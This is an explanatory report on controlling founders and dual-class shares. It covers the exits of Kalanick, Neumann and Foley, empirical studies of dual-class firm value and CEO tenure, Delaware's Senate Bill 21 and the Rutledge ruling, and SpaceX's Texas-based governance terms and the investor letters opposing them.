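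*Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023), a study of founders who lost their posts despite holding strong rights, puts the investors' share of the votes at only 40 percent. It also says Kalanick held most of the votes, which is probably too high. Reports on a lawsuit in August 2017 put his share at about 16 percent, so he would have needed allies such as his Uber co-founder Garrett Camp to win a shareholder vote. He still had a realistic chance of keeping his post, and could have put three supporters on the board at once.

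Kalanick kept his right to the seats after resigning as chief executive. He took one himself, so he stayed on the board after giving up the seat reserved for the chief executive. In August 2017, the venture capital firm Benchmark, one of the investors behind the letter, sued him for fraud in Delaware. Benchmark had approved the three seats in 2016. It now alleged that he had concealed Greyball and the risk of a lawsuit from Waymo, and it asked the court to cancel the seats and remove him. Kalanick denied the allegations, and a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration.

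In late September, Kalanick filled the other two seats without warning Uber, appointing Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The board was days away from voting on a plan to end supervoting shares and accept a large investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. It approved the plan unanimously, with Kalanick and both of his appointees voting in favour.

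Benchmark dropped its lawsuit in January 2018 as part of the SoftBank deal. Aran and Pollman report that Kalanick sold nearly a third of his 10 percent stake and that the board grew from 11 to 17 seats. The three seats he had filled went from 27 to 18 percent of the board, and he agreed that a majority of directors would have to approve anyone he later chose for those seats. He left the board in December 2019, after selling the rest of his shares.

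His right to fill board seats could not keep him in his job, but afterwards it gave him a place on the board that investors could not easily take away, and something to bargain with when they wanted a settlement.

### Adam Neumann's votes at WeWork

Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office rental company WeWork, had most of the votes because some of his shares carried 20 votes each. WeWork's filing for its 2019 stock market listing also gave his wife, Rebekah, a role in choosing his successor if he died or became unable to work.

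Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019. When it published its accounts in August, prospective buyers saw heavy losses and several dealings between Neumann and the company. In September, WeWork cut his votes to ten per share and removed his wife's role in choosing his successor. The listing still failed, even though bankers were by then discussing a valuation below $15 billion.

WeWork was spending cash quickly and had counted on the listing to raise money. Banks had promised to lend it another $6 billion, but only if it raised at least $3 billion by selling shares to the public, so without the listing it lost both the loans and the share proceeds. SoftBank, its largest investor, could supply the money but wanted Neumann gone.

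His own finances were also at risk. JPMorgan, UBS and Credit Suisse had lent him hundreds of millions of dollars, secured mainly by his WeWork shares. If the shares lost enough value, the banks could demand cash, more shares or his property. He joined the rest of the board in voting for his departure and resigned as chief executive on September 24.

In October SoftBank agreed to rescue the company. It offered to buy most of Neumann's shares, pay him consulting fees and lend him $500 million to repay the banks. The two sides later went to court over the terms and settled. Neumann could not use his votes to keep WeWork supplied with cash, but SoftBank had to pay him to give them up. Ordinary chief executives rarely leave a failing company on such terms.

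### What pushes a controlling founder out

Aran and Pollman argue that Uber and WeWork fit a wider pattern in which a founder with enough votes to stay may still be better off leaving, because fighting would damage the company and the founder's own wealth. They group the causes of such departures into money, legal trouble, pressure from staff and the public, and the founder's personal life.

Private investors often supply money in stages, so a young company must keep returning to them. Even an investor without a board majority can refuse to fund the next round, and other investors may take that refusal as a warning. This leverage weakens once the company is profitable or has large cash reserves.

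A founder's personal debts can become urgent even when the company has enough money. John Foley of Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, held nearly 40 percent of the votes, and two other founders held another 18 percent. He had used about a fifth of his shares as security for loans. Those shares, once worth more than $300 million, fell to about a tenth of that value, and Goldman Sachs repeatedly asked him for more security. Meanwhile, the investment fund Blackwells campaigned for his removal, quoting his description of himself as a poor manager. He stepped down as chief executive in February 2022 and left the board that September. Foley denied that the loans were the main reason, though leaving the board made it easier for him to sell or pledge more shares.

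Parker Conrad lost his job at Zenefits, a maker of personnel software, in 2016 because of legal trouble. He had written a program that let staff get around the licensing rules for insurance brokers. Conrad controlled three of the four board seats and could have fought his investors, but he instead used the seats to negotiate severance pay and the right to keep his shares.

A regulator achieved less at Musk's Tesla. A 2018 settlement with the SEC made Musk give up the chairmanship, but he remained chief executive and asked Denholm to replace him as chair. The settlement also required Tesla to oversee his public statements. McCormick found that the committee responsible did not review his tweets, and Denholm testified that she was not sure the committee was meeting its obligations.

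Employees can pressure a founder by resigning, protesting or talking to reporters. At Pinterest, an image-sharing company, staff staged an online walkout over complaints of discrimination. Ben Silbermann, its co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in 2022 while holding 37 percent of the votes. But Pinterest's shares had also fallen 76 percent, so the protest was probably not the only reason. Such pressures tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them a founder could have survived alone.

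These cases show that holding most of the votes is sometimes not enough to control a board. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Aran and Pollman selected founders who had left. Aran and Pollman also define ousting broadly, as any resignation under pressure, and acknowledge that its frequency is difficult to measure. Some of the founders they count as ousted kept senior positions. Silbermann became executive chairman, as did Matthew Salzberg of the meal delivery company Blue Apron, who held that position for almost four years.

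Pressure may also come too late to help the company, and investors who rely on a crisis to remove a bad founder have to accept the losses that create the crisis. Elizabeth Holmes, who had 100 votes per share at the blood-testing company Theranos, lost power only as its fraud came to light and the business collapsed.

### A founder whose company needs no new money

The pressures depend on different facts about the company and its founder, so a profitable business escapes some of them and not others.

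| Pressure | When it can move a controlling founder | If the company needs no new money |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The company will run out of cash without them | Little force |
| The founder's lenders | The founder has borrowed against shares that have lost value | Just as strong, if the founder has such debts |
| Regulators and courts | The penalty threatens the business or applies to the founder personally | The company can pay most fines, but not serve a ban for its founder |
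| Employees | Many essential people will leave, and the company cannot replace them | Weaker, because it can offer more pay |
| Publicity | Customers, recruits or regulators act on it | Weak without their help |
| The founder's own wishes | The founder no longer wants the job | Unchanged |

Mark Zuckerberg's experience at Meta fits the last column well. Meta's shares lost more than half their value in 2022, a fall about as bad as some that preceded other founders' departures. But Meta paid for its virtual reality projects out of advertising profits, so it didn't need new funding that angry shareholders could refuse. Selling their shares reduced Zuckerberg's wealth but didn't threaten the company's supply of cash, and he stayed in his job. He had said in 2019 that he would have lost it at several points without voting control.

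Business Insider reported in 2022 that Meta was also paying extra to hire people who feared that working there would harm their careers. This suggests Meta could survive a general loss of goodwill, though at some expense. If people with scarce skills left suddenly, higher pay would be less likely to solve the problem, particularly if they all objected to the same person.

Meta could also afford its 2019 privacy fine, and the settlement left Zuckerberg in office. A court or regulator with the power to disqualify him from running a public company could force him out despite his votes and Meta's money. It would first need to prove misconduct serious enough to justify disqualification, and poor judgement alone would not qualify.

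SpaceX is a less certain case. Its share sale gave Musk time, but heavy spending on AI could use up the money. If the company has to raise more, new investors could refuse to invest unless he leaves or the charter is changed, just as SoftBank required Neumann to leave. Musk could then reject their terms and spend less on AI instead.

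## Do founder-controlled companies perform worse?

Zuckerberg, Musk, Kalanick and Neumann are too few and too unusual to show whether founder control usually harms a company. Studies of larger groups have found mixed results. Young companies with dual-class shares have tended to be worth more than similar companies with one class of shares, while older dual-class companies have tended to be worth less. Where insiders' voting power far exceeds their economic stake, other shareholders seem to get less value from the company's cash, acquisitions and investments. But there is no clear evidence that founders with dual-class shares stay chief executive longer than other founders.

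Most of these studies compare dual-class companies with single-class ones, but a founder was chief executive or chair at only about a third of the dual-class companies in the Field and Lowry study that Adams and Ferreira review.

### The case against unequal votes

A founder who wastes the company's money bears only part of the cost. Suppose a project would lose the company $100 million but bring prestige or perks worth $20 million to the founder. A founder who owns 39 percent of the company would lose $39 million through the shares and should refuse. A founder who owns 13.5 percent, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, would lose only $13.5 million, for a net gain of $6.5 million. Most hired chief executives own far less, but their shareholders can replace them.

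Voting control can keep a founder in charge after their judgement has declined. In 2017, Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that the risks of unequal voting rights grow over time, so shareholders should not accept them indefinitely.

### The case for protecting the founder

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, consider founders whose plans are better than their investors believe. An idiosyncratic vision is a plan whose value the founder can see but cannot prove to others. If investors lose faith in the plan or the founder halfway through, a founder who controls the company can still finish it.

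In a model by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), which Adams and Ferreira discuss, a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If shareholders might vote the founder out over early results, the quick project is safer for the founder. Dual-class shares remove that threat, but they also let an untalented founder keep the job with little effort. In the model, founders with strong reputations choose dual-class shares in industries where slow projects are worth the most.

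In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019) argue that a founder's perks can benefit the other shareholders, at least for a while, by making the founder work harder. A founder may spend years on work that has little value outside the company. Once the work is done, shareholders could dismiss the founder and keep the results, and a founder who expects this will put in less effort. A founder with secure control can expect to stay and divert some of the company's future cash for personal use, and so has more reason to do the work.

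Suppose the founder keeps a fraction s of the shares, diverts a fraction b of the company's cash and values each diverted dollar at γ. For each dollar the company earns, the founder gains

s(1 − b) + γb = s + (γ − s)b.

Without diversion, the founder would gain only s per dollar. If s is 0.2, γ is 0.6 and b averages 0.1, diversion raises the gain from 20 to 24 cents. In the model, the founder's effort and the company's cash rise in proportion to this gain, so the company earns 20 percent more. The other shareholders gain in any year when the founder diverts less than a sixth of the cash, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Kim and colleagues assume that founders divert more the longer they stay, so the other shareholders gain in the early years and lose later. If they are right, both theories of founder control could be correct about the same company at different times.

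### Can separate votes make a founder easier to replace?

Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) found conditions under which separating votes from economic stakes, as dual-class shares do, would make a founder easier to replace, even though such shares look like an obstacle. Ferreira also co-wrote the review with Adams, which features this result prominently.

Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of a company and would make it worth $1 billion, while an outsider who also owns some shares would make it worth $1.2 billion. If the founder can transfer votes without selling shares, the founder should be willing to do so, because the founder's stake would rise from $200 million to $240 million. Neither has a reason to exaggerate how well they would run the company, since putting the weaker manager in charge would reduce the value of their own shares. If votes cannot be separated from shares, the outsider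 must buy much of the founder's stake. The founder knows more about the company's prospects under the existing plan and can hold out for a higher price by overstating them. The deal may then fail even though both sides could have gained.

This version assumes that the founder cares only about the shares' value. A founder who enjoys running the company, or believes nobody else could carry out the plan, may refuse to give up the votes at any realistic price. Ferreira and his co-authors also consider a rule requiring whoever is in charge to own a minimum stake, which could limit self-dealing. Some shares must then change hands, and the transfer can fail if the founder already owns too much.

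The evidence on takeovers is mixed. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012), which Adams and Ferreira's review also covers, followed 142 US companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies. But dominant shareholders held 47 percent of the shares on average before the switch, so many could probably have blocked a takeover without dual-class shares.

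Among newer technology companies, those with dual-class shares are acquired less often. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) matched 79 dual-class companies with 158 single-class ones of roughly similar size, industry and listing year. All were US companies that had venture capital backing and went public between 2002 and 2020. By July 2025, buyers had acquired 15 percent of the dual-class companies and 31 percent of the others. This may be because a founder who sells the company loses the extra votes as well as the job. Companies that hoped to find a buyer may also have been less likely to choose dual-class shares.

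### Value, pay and acquisitions

Researchers often measure a company's value with Tobin's q, which is roughly its market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. A q of 3 means investors value the company at about three times that accounting value.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) assembled the first comprehensive list of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the economic stake. Among these companies, Tobin's q (market value relative to the book value of assets) was higher where insiders had a larger economic stake and lower where they had more votes.

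A company's value can also affect who owns it, so Gompers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of ownership by using features fixed at listing, such as whether the company was named after a person. The link between value and insiders' votes then largely disappeared, while the link between value and their economic stake mostly held. Adams and Ferreira doubt this method because founding families are often involved in companies named after a person, which can affect value directly. The most consistent finding is therefore that companies are worth more when insiders own more of them, while the evidence that extra votes reduce value is weaker.

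Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to look for ways insiders might benefit at other shareholders' expense. Their largest sample covered 503 companies from 1995 to 2003. Insiders at these companies held, on average, 66.8 percent of the votes and 39.4 percent of the economic stake. At companies with a higher ratio of votes to economic stake, chief executives earned more and large increases in capital spending added less to shareholder value. Share prices also reacted less favourably to these companies' acquisition announcements, and the companies were less likely to abandon deals that investors disliked.

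An extra dollar of cash was also worth less to shareholders at these companies, but the effect was modest and only marginally statistically significant. Masulis and colleagues estimated that raising the ratio of votes to economic stake from 1 to the sample's average of 2.2 reduced the value of an extra dollar by about 4.5 cents.

All these patterns were stronger where insiders held more than half the votes, as they do at Meta and SpaceX. But the ratio rises when insiders own less as well as when they have more votes, so a small economic stake could explain the results. Family and media businesses also dominated the dual-class companies of that period and may be a poor guide to today's technology companies.

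Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) asked whether the effect changes as a company ages. According to Adams and Ferreira, the data cover US listings from 1980 to 2019. Cremers and his co-authors matched each of 563 dual-class companies with a single-class company in the same industry that had similar assets and profitability and had listed within two years of it. At the end of the listing year, average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14 percent. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the premium lasted through year six and became a discount of about 0.2 in q from year seven.

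Only dual-class companies run by founders younger than 49, the median age, had the early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their economic stake had widened. On average, insiders' economic stake fell from 44 to 34 percent over the first eight years, while the gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. These results fit both the idea that founders contribute most early on and the fear that their control does more harm as they sell shares.

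Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among companies that changed their share structure. They identified about 230 companies that switched to dual-class shares and about 350 that gave them up, using records from 1971 to 2022. They compared each group's change in value with that of companies that kept their existing structure. In the year of a switch to dual-class shares, q rose by 0.21 more than at companies that kept a single class. Most of the gain remained after five years, but it had essentially disappeared by the tenth.

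Investors seemed to expect dual-class shares to work better at younger companies. When companies no more than 12 years old announced a switch to dual-class shares, their share prices rose by 2.9 percent on average after allowing for market movements. At older companies the average change was 3.5 percentage points lower, which implies a slight fall. Companies that switched also produced more patents for years afterwards, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that founders worked harder.

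Before the switches, value and patents had followed similar paths at companies that switched to dual-class shares and those that didn't, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison at a single date. But insiders chose to switch, and may have done so when they expected good results. Many of the switches also probably predate the exchanges' 1994 rule against reducing existing shareholders' votes, and involved companies quite unlike those that now list with supervoting shares from the start.

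### Boards and time in office

Adams and Ferreira compared boards at US companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. At listing, dual-class companies averaged 7.4 directors and single-class companies 7.6. Non-executives made up 77 percent of directors at dual-class companies and 81 percent at single-class companies, and the average director was about 55 in both groups. These figures, like the exchanges' independence tests, cannot show who chose the directors or how willing they were to challenge the founder.

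Baran and Forst (2015), a smaller study that Adams and Ferreira also review, found clearer differences among 189 dual-class companies between 2000 and 2012. Boards had fewer independent directors and more employees and family members when the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their economic stake was wider.

Studies of how long chief executives stay seem to contradict each other, largely because they treat acquisitions and unfinished terms differently.

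| Measure | Dual-class | Single-class | Companies and departures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the chief executive leaves (Aran and colleagues) | 5.6 years | 4.4 years | An acquisition counts as a departure |
| Annual chance of leaving without an acquisition or other company exit (Aran and colleagues) | 7.0% | 7.6% | Resignations and dismissals |
| Founders still chief executive after seven years (Adams and Ferreira) | 75% | 67% | Only companies still in the data after seven years |
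| Average completed founder term, listings from 2000 to 2025 (Adams and Ferreira) | 5.1 years | 5.4 years | Omits founders still in the job |
| Average completed founder term, listings from 2000 to 2015 (Adams and Ferreira) | 7.5 years | 6.0 years | Omits founders still in the job |
| Expected founder time in the job during the first ten years (Adams and Ferreira) | 7.25 years | 7.12 years | Includes founders still in the job |

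Averages of completed terms are misleading because they exclude founders who are still in the job, and dual-class listings are more recent. If a company listed in 2021, a term completed by 2025 can have lasted at most four years. Dropping listings after 2015 reduces this problem and reverses the result, but it also removes most of the recent founder-led companies.

The figures of 75 and 67 percent come from 920 companies, only 134 of them dual-class. About 63 of those 134 had a founder as chief executive at listing, so the eight-point difference amounts to about five founders. The sample also leaves out every company acquired within seven years.

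A better method includes founders who are still in office for as long as there is data on them, as medical researchers do with patients still alive when a trial ends. Suppose 100 founders start and ten leave in the first year, so 90 percent remain. Another 30 then drop out of the data because their companies listed too recently to have second-year data. If six of the remaining 60 leave in the second year, 90 percent of that group stays, and the estimated chance of lasting two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Using this method, Adams and Ferreira found that dual-class founders stayed about seven weeks longer than other founders during the first ten years. The margin of error ran from six months shorter to nine months longer, so the difference could easily be zero.

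Aran and colleagues used a similar method, but counted an acquisition as the end of the chief executive's term. Almost all of their 1.2-year gap in tenure arose because single-class companies were acquired more often. When they looked only at resignations and dismissals, they found no significant difference. Poor results mattered at dual-class companies, since those in the worst-performing fifth were about four times as likely to lose their chief executive in the following year as those in the best-performing fifth.

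It is less clear whether poor results mattered as much at dual-class companies as at single-class ones. Aran and colleagues attribute 66 percent of departures at dual-class companies to poor performance, compared with 59 percent at single-class ones. But the margin of error for the difference runs from 46 percentage points lower at dual-class companies to 56 points higher, so the sample is too small to rule out even a large protective effect from dual-class shares.

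The study is also weak evidence about founders who control the vote, because only 11 of its 79 dual-class chief executives held a majority of the votes just after listing. On average, the chief executives held 25.6 percent and venture capital investors together held 37 percent. Many of these chief executives could have lost a shareholder vote, unlike Zuckerberg or Musk.

A founder can also step down as chief executive and keep much of the job's power. Of 31 dual-class chief executives who resigned, were dismissed or left because of illness, 21 kept another role at the company, 16 of them as chair, and four later became chief executive again. They held an average of 36.1 percent of the votes when they stepped down. Cremers and his co-authors count such roles as continued leadership, which helps explain why they report that nearly 88 percent of dual-class companies with founder-managers still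 had the founder in a leading position after eight years. They also count a founder as having stayed if the company was acquired within that time. Their broader definition is better suited to judging whether founders keep their influence than to measuring turnover in the top job.

### What the averages leave out

Founders and early investors choose the share structure, so dual-class and single-class companies may have differed from the start. A founder with an especially promising company can demand both a high share price and extra votes. Dual-class companies would then list at a premium even if the extra votes had no effect, and Cremers and his co-authors accept that this may partly explain the premium. Founders who fear dismissal also have more reason to bargain for protection, which could skew the comparison the other way.

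In 1934, Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares, which were common there, in a rare case of a law taking the choice away from companies. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025), also in Adams and Ferreira's review, found that investors reacted positively at companies that had adopted unequal votes later, but slightly negatively at companies that had begun with them. However, the law affected all these companies at once, so their share prices may have moved together for other reasons.

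Acquisitions and failures also complicate comparisons made years after listing. Aran and colleagues report that fewer than half of the dual-class companies with founder-managers in Cremers and his co-authors' matched sample survived for eight years. The comparison will understate the later dual-class discount if buyers tend to acquire the better single-class companies, because those that remain will look worse, and will overstate it if buyers mostly rescue weak companies.

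An average across companies can also hide what happens at the largest ones. Suppose founder control reduces the value of 99 companies worth $1 billion each by 10 percent, but raises the value of one company worth $1 trillion by 10 percent. The average effect is a loss of 9.8 percent, yet the companies together gain about $90 billion. Kim and colleagues found that dual-class companies made up more than 9 percent of US stock market value between 2013 and 2022. A few giants such as Alphabet and Meta account for much of that. Founder control may not have harmed these giants even if its average effect is negative, but their success doesn't show that it helps the typical company.

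Share returns are an even less direct measure of how well a founder runs a company. Investors who expect self-dealing can pay less for the shares and then earn a normal return even if it happens. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), whom Adams and Ferreira review, found this pattern among 2,622 US listings in the 1990s, including 253 dual-class ones. Dual-class shares sold for less relative to earnings, but their later returns were not abnormally low, so the cost fell on the insiders who had sold shares at the lower price.

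High returns are also hard to interpret. Anderson and colleagues (2023), also in the review, found that from 2001 to 2017, outside shareholders in dual-class family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than those in single-class companies without a controlling family. They interpret the difference as compensation for the risk that the family would mistreat outside shareholders, but it could also mean that investors had underestimated the founders' skill.

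None of these studies measures harm to people who do not own the company's shares. Such harm lowers a company's market value only if investors expect it to cost the company money through, for example, fines or lost customers. Meta's shareholders will bear the cost of its 2026 child-safety settlement, but its earlier share price could have reflected the harm the states alleged only as far as investors expected Meta to pay for it.

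## What can courts, stock exchanges and investors do about a controlling founder?

Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still sue, press the stock exchanges for stricter rules, or refuse to buy the shares. Most of these checks can stop a particular decision or make someone pay for it, but few can change who sits on the board.

| Check | What starts it | What it can do | Effect on the board |
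|---|---|---|---|
| Court review of a founder's deal with the company | A shareholder sues | Block or cancel the deal, or award damages | None directly |
| Suit over poor supervision | A shareholder sues on the company's behalf | Make directors or executives repay the company | None directly |
| Stock exchange rules | A company lists, or breaks a rule | Demand changes or delist the shares | Can require independent directors, but exempts controlled companies from most of this |
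| Sunset clause | A date or event named in the charter | End the founder's extra votes | Lets others outvote the founder, if the founder's economic stake is small enough |
| Separate vote for public shareholders | A law, a charter or the founder's own offer | Reject a deal or a candidate | Can decide any seats that the rules reserve for it |
| Pressure from investors | Investors write, sell or refuse to buy | Lower the share price or embarrass the company | None unless the founder agrees |

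### How Delaware reviews a founder's deals

Delaware's courts usually leave business decisions alone. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted loyally, so a shareholder who sues over a decision that merely turned out badly will normally lose early. The courts have been much stricter when a controlling shareholder gains something that other shareholders don't, for instance by selling the company an asset. The controller may then have to prove "entire fairness", that both the price and the process were fair. Judges can seldom decide whether a deal was fair without hearing evidence, so these cases are expensive to defend.

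Controllers gradually gained ways to avoid this test, as the Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). In cases from 1985 and 1994, the court held that approval by an independent committee, or by most of the other shareholders, moved the burden of proof to the person suing. In 2014, the court went further and applied the business judgment rule to a controller who used both protections when buying out the other shareholders. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match, it held that controllers needed both protections to get the business judgment rule for any deal that gave them a special benefit.

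This kind of court review depends on a conflict of interest. The business judgment rule still protects a founder who stakes the company on a bad idea but gains nothing that other shareholders don't. For example, such review would hardly affect Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality.

### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's legislature relaxed these rules in March 2025 by passing Senate Bill 21, with votes of 20 to none in one house and 32 to seven in the other. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people saw the bill as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state.

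Under the amended section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a controller needs only one of the two protections, except in a deal that takes the company private, which still needs both. A controller who uses neither must show that the deal was fair. A committee needs at least two members whom the board considers free of any interest in the deal, and it must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal. Its members must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence.

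The bill also made it harder to challenge the committee's members. A court must presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director is independent of both the company and the controller under the exchange's tests. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome this presumption. Under the bill, a controller's nomination of a director, or vote for one, is not by itself evidence of bias. Delaware law now has much the same weakness as the exchange tests, which ignore who chose the director.

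Three directors negotiated Facebook's 2016 plan for non-voting shares, and one of them, Marc Andreessen, secretly coached Zuckerberg. Under the new section, the other two directors' approval could protect such a plan even if a court found that Andreessen was not disinterested because of the coaching. The shareholders' best remaining argument might be that the other two did not know about his messages and so lacked a material fact.

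*Rutledge* tested whether the bill was constitutional. Clearway Energy had paid its majority shareholder $117 million for an asset connected to an Idaho wind project. A committee approved the purchase, but the public shareholders had no separate vote. A shareholder claimed that Clearway had overpaid, and argued that the legislature could neither take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant a remedy nor apply the new rules to past deals. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both constitutional arguments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims, although under rules less favourable to the shareholder. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Clearway had paid a fair price.

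Courts can still decide whether a committee met the bill's conditions. The section also preserves their power to issue injunctions against measures intended to prevent a change in the board's membership. A shareholder might seek such an injunction against a founder who tried to cancel a sunset clause, though the section does not mention this case.

The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock read the bill more narrowly. They argued that it distinguishes controllers who meet the statute's definition from those whom earlier cases would have recognised, and so does not entirely displace the *Match* ruling. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disagreed with them and defended the bill, saying that it had "caused no discernible havoc". In *Rutledge*, the court said that the legislature had displaced *Match*,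 which supports the broader reading, but it was answering a different question.

### A warning about unbound controllers

In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) predict that the looser rules will harm investors and the economy. They estimate that US controlled companies are together worth more than $13 trillion, and that Delaware companies make up 92 percent of that value. They expect controllers to take larger pay awards, buy big parts of the company for themselves, favour their other businesses, move the company to states with weaker rules, issue non-voting shares and remove sunset clauses. They found that few charters with such clauses required public shareholders to approve a removal.

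Their main worry is that these changes reinforce each other. A controller who sells shares but keeps the votes has less to lose from a harmful decision. If the controller owns a fraction α of the company, and a decision brings the controller a private benefit B but reduces the company's value by L, the controller gains whenever

B > αL, or L < B/α.

With a stake of about 13.5 percent, Zuckerberg would come out ahead from a decision that brought him a private benefit of $100 million as long as it lost the company less than about $740 million. If he sold two-thirds of that stake but kept his votes, as Facebook's 2016 plan would have allowed, he would own 4.5 percent and that limit would rise to about $2.2 billion. This calculation covers only his incentives and does not show that he would make such a decision.

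Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that independent directors will prevent this. A controller can interview candidates until two seem likely to agree, then replace them and try again if they unexpectedly refuse.

Fisch (2026), a law professor who commented on the paper at a conference in Singapore, asked whether the earlier amount of litigation had been right. Critics have long argued that shareholder lawsuits are too common and reduce companies' value, but the evidence is mixed. She also pointed out that SpaceX's terms come from Texas law and its own charter, and asked why investors were lining up to buy its shares if those terms were so harmful. Bebchuk and Kastiel had already offered one answer in a January 2026 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also called *Controllers Unbound*, where they argued that even institutional investors underestimate the harm.

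Experts also disagree about whether the bill restored the older law. Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that *Match*, the Tesla pay ruling and another recent case departed from how Delaware courts used to treat controllers. Laster, the judge in the Moelis case, replied that fairness review had never applied only to buyouts and asset sales, according to the DealLawyers.com post *Controlling Stockholders* (2026). The history in *Rutledge* partly supports each side, because the court traces the duty to prove fairness in self-dealing to 1971 but did not require both protections outside buyouts until 2024.

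Nobody yet has good evidence of the bill's effects. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that it lowers Delaware's score on an international index of protection against self-dealing from at least 0.75 to 0.5, out of 1, but they caution against using the drop to calculate the bill's cost precisely. Fisch adds that research on self-dealing abroad mostly covers companies without dual-class shares. The incentive they describe is real, but its effect will depend on how many controllers act on it.

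### Texas law and SpaceX's bylaws

Tesla and SpaceX are both Texas companies, so Delaware's rules do not govern them. Both have used the 2025 Texas law to require shareholders to hold 3 percent of the company, the highest threshold the law allows, before bringing a derivative suit (one on the company's behalf). At SpaceX's valuation when it listed, 3 percent was worth about $53 billion.

SpaceX also restricts shareholder proposals. According to the Council of Institutional Investors, a shareholder making one must have held at least 3 percent of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. After the listing, shareholders other than Musk together had about 18 percent of the votes, so nobody can meet the second condition without soliciting him.

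Another set of bylaws limits lawsuits in which shareholders seek money for themselves. Law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) how these bylaws would apply to a claim that SpaceX had misled people who bought its shares on the stock market. The claim would first go to the Texas Business Court, a state court. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against securities fraud, so the Business Court would have to turn it away. The claim would then go to private arbitration. Claims about the documents for the original share sale, and claims under state law, stay in the Business Court.

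Neither place allows shareholders to bring a class action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same complaint. Suppose a false statement costs a million shareholders $500 each, and proving it would cost $5 million. A class action over the $500 million loss would make sense, but it would not make sense for one shareholder to spend $5 million to recover $500.

Some criticism of the arbitration terms was overstated. Three pension officials warned before the public filing that investors could not appeal on the merits, and Fortune (2026) later reported a similar objection. But according to Manesh, the bylaws require written reasons and allow a court to review the result as it would a Texas civil judgment. It is uncertain whether federal arbitration law permits such broad review.

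SpaceX could include these terms because the SEC changed its policy in September 2025 and stopped treating mandatory arbitration as a reason to delay a listing. Delaware responded by forbidding its companies to require arbitration of internal disputes, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) explains. The SEC left the courts to decide whether a particular clause is enforceable. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expected a challenge and thought the class-action ban could leave the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

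Letting insiders sell shares soon after a listing may also weaken investors' ability to sue. Buyers can sue over false statements in a listing document only if they can trace their shares to that listing. Companies commonly stop insiders from selling for 180 days, which keeps older shares out of the market. SpaceX let some holders sell much sooner, including up to 20 percent of their shares shortly after its second-quarter results, though Musk had to wait 366 days. The Council points out that once old and new shares mix, a buyer can rarely prove which kind they bought.

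Defenders of the Texas law say it puts shareholder democracy ahead of intervention by judges, as in Bloomberg Government's *Texas Business Reforms Show Shareholder Democracy Is Thriving*. That argument has some force at a company like Tesla, where investors other than Musk hold most of the votes, but it is much weaker at SpaceX, where Musk can win every vote on his own.

### The letters to SpaceX

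Investors had the most leverage before the listing, when SpaceX still wanted their money. On May 13, 2026, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote their *Letter to SpaceX* on behalf of public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion in assets. They asked for equal votes or a sunset within seven years, an end to Musk's veto over his own removal, and a mostly independent board with a separate chair. They also asked SpaceX to drop compulsory arbitration and the 3 percent rule, and to let public shareholders vote separately on large deals with Musk's other companies.

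The last request was based on SpaceX's purchase of xAI, Tesla's reported $2 billion investment in SpaceX, and SpaceX's plan to free Musk and certain directors from any duty to offer it business opportunities or to avoid competing with it. The Council noted that plan in its own letter on June 9, which state treasurers, pension funds and asset managers also signed.

SpaceX did not answer questions about the first letter, according to Reuters' *New York, California pension leaders oppose 'extreme' SpaceX control structure*. It listed days after the second letter with the disputed terms in place and raised all the money it had sought. Its shares reached $225.64 on June 16, 67 percent above the listing price, then fell more than 20 percent within a week. The National Law Review (2026) lists a governance backlash, cautious analysts and financial pressure among the causes. But a 20 percent fall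 from the peak would still have left the shares about a third above the listing price, so investors hardly punished SpaceX for its terms.

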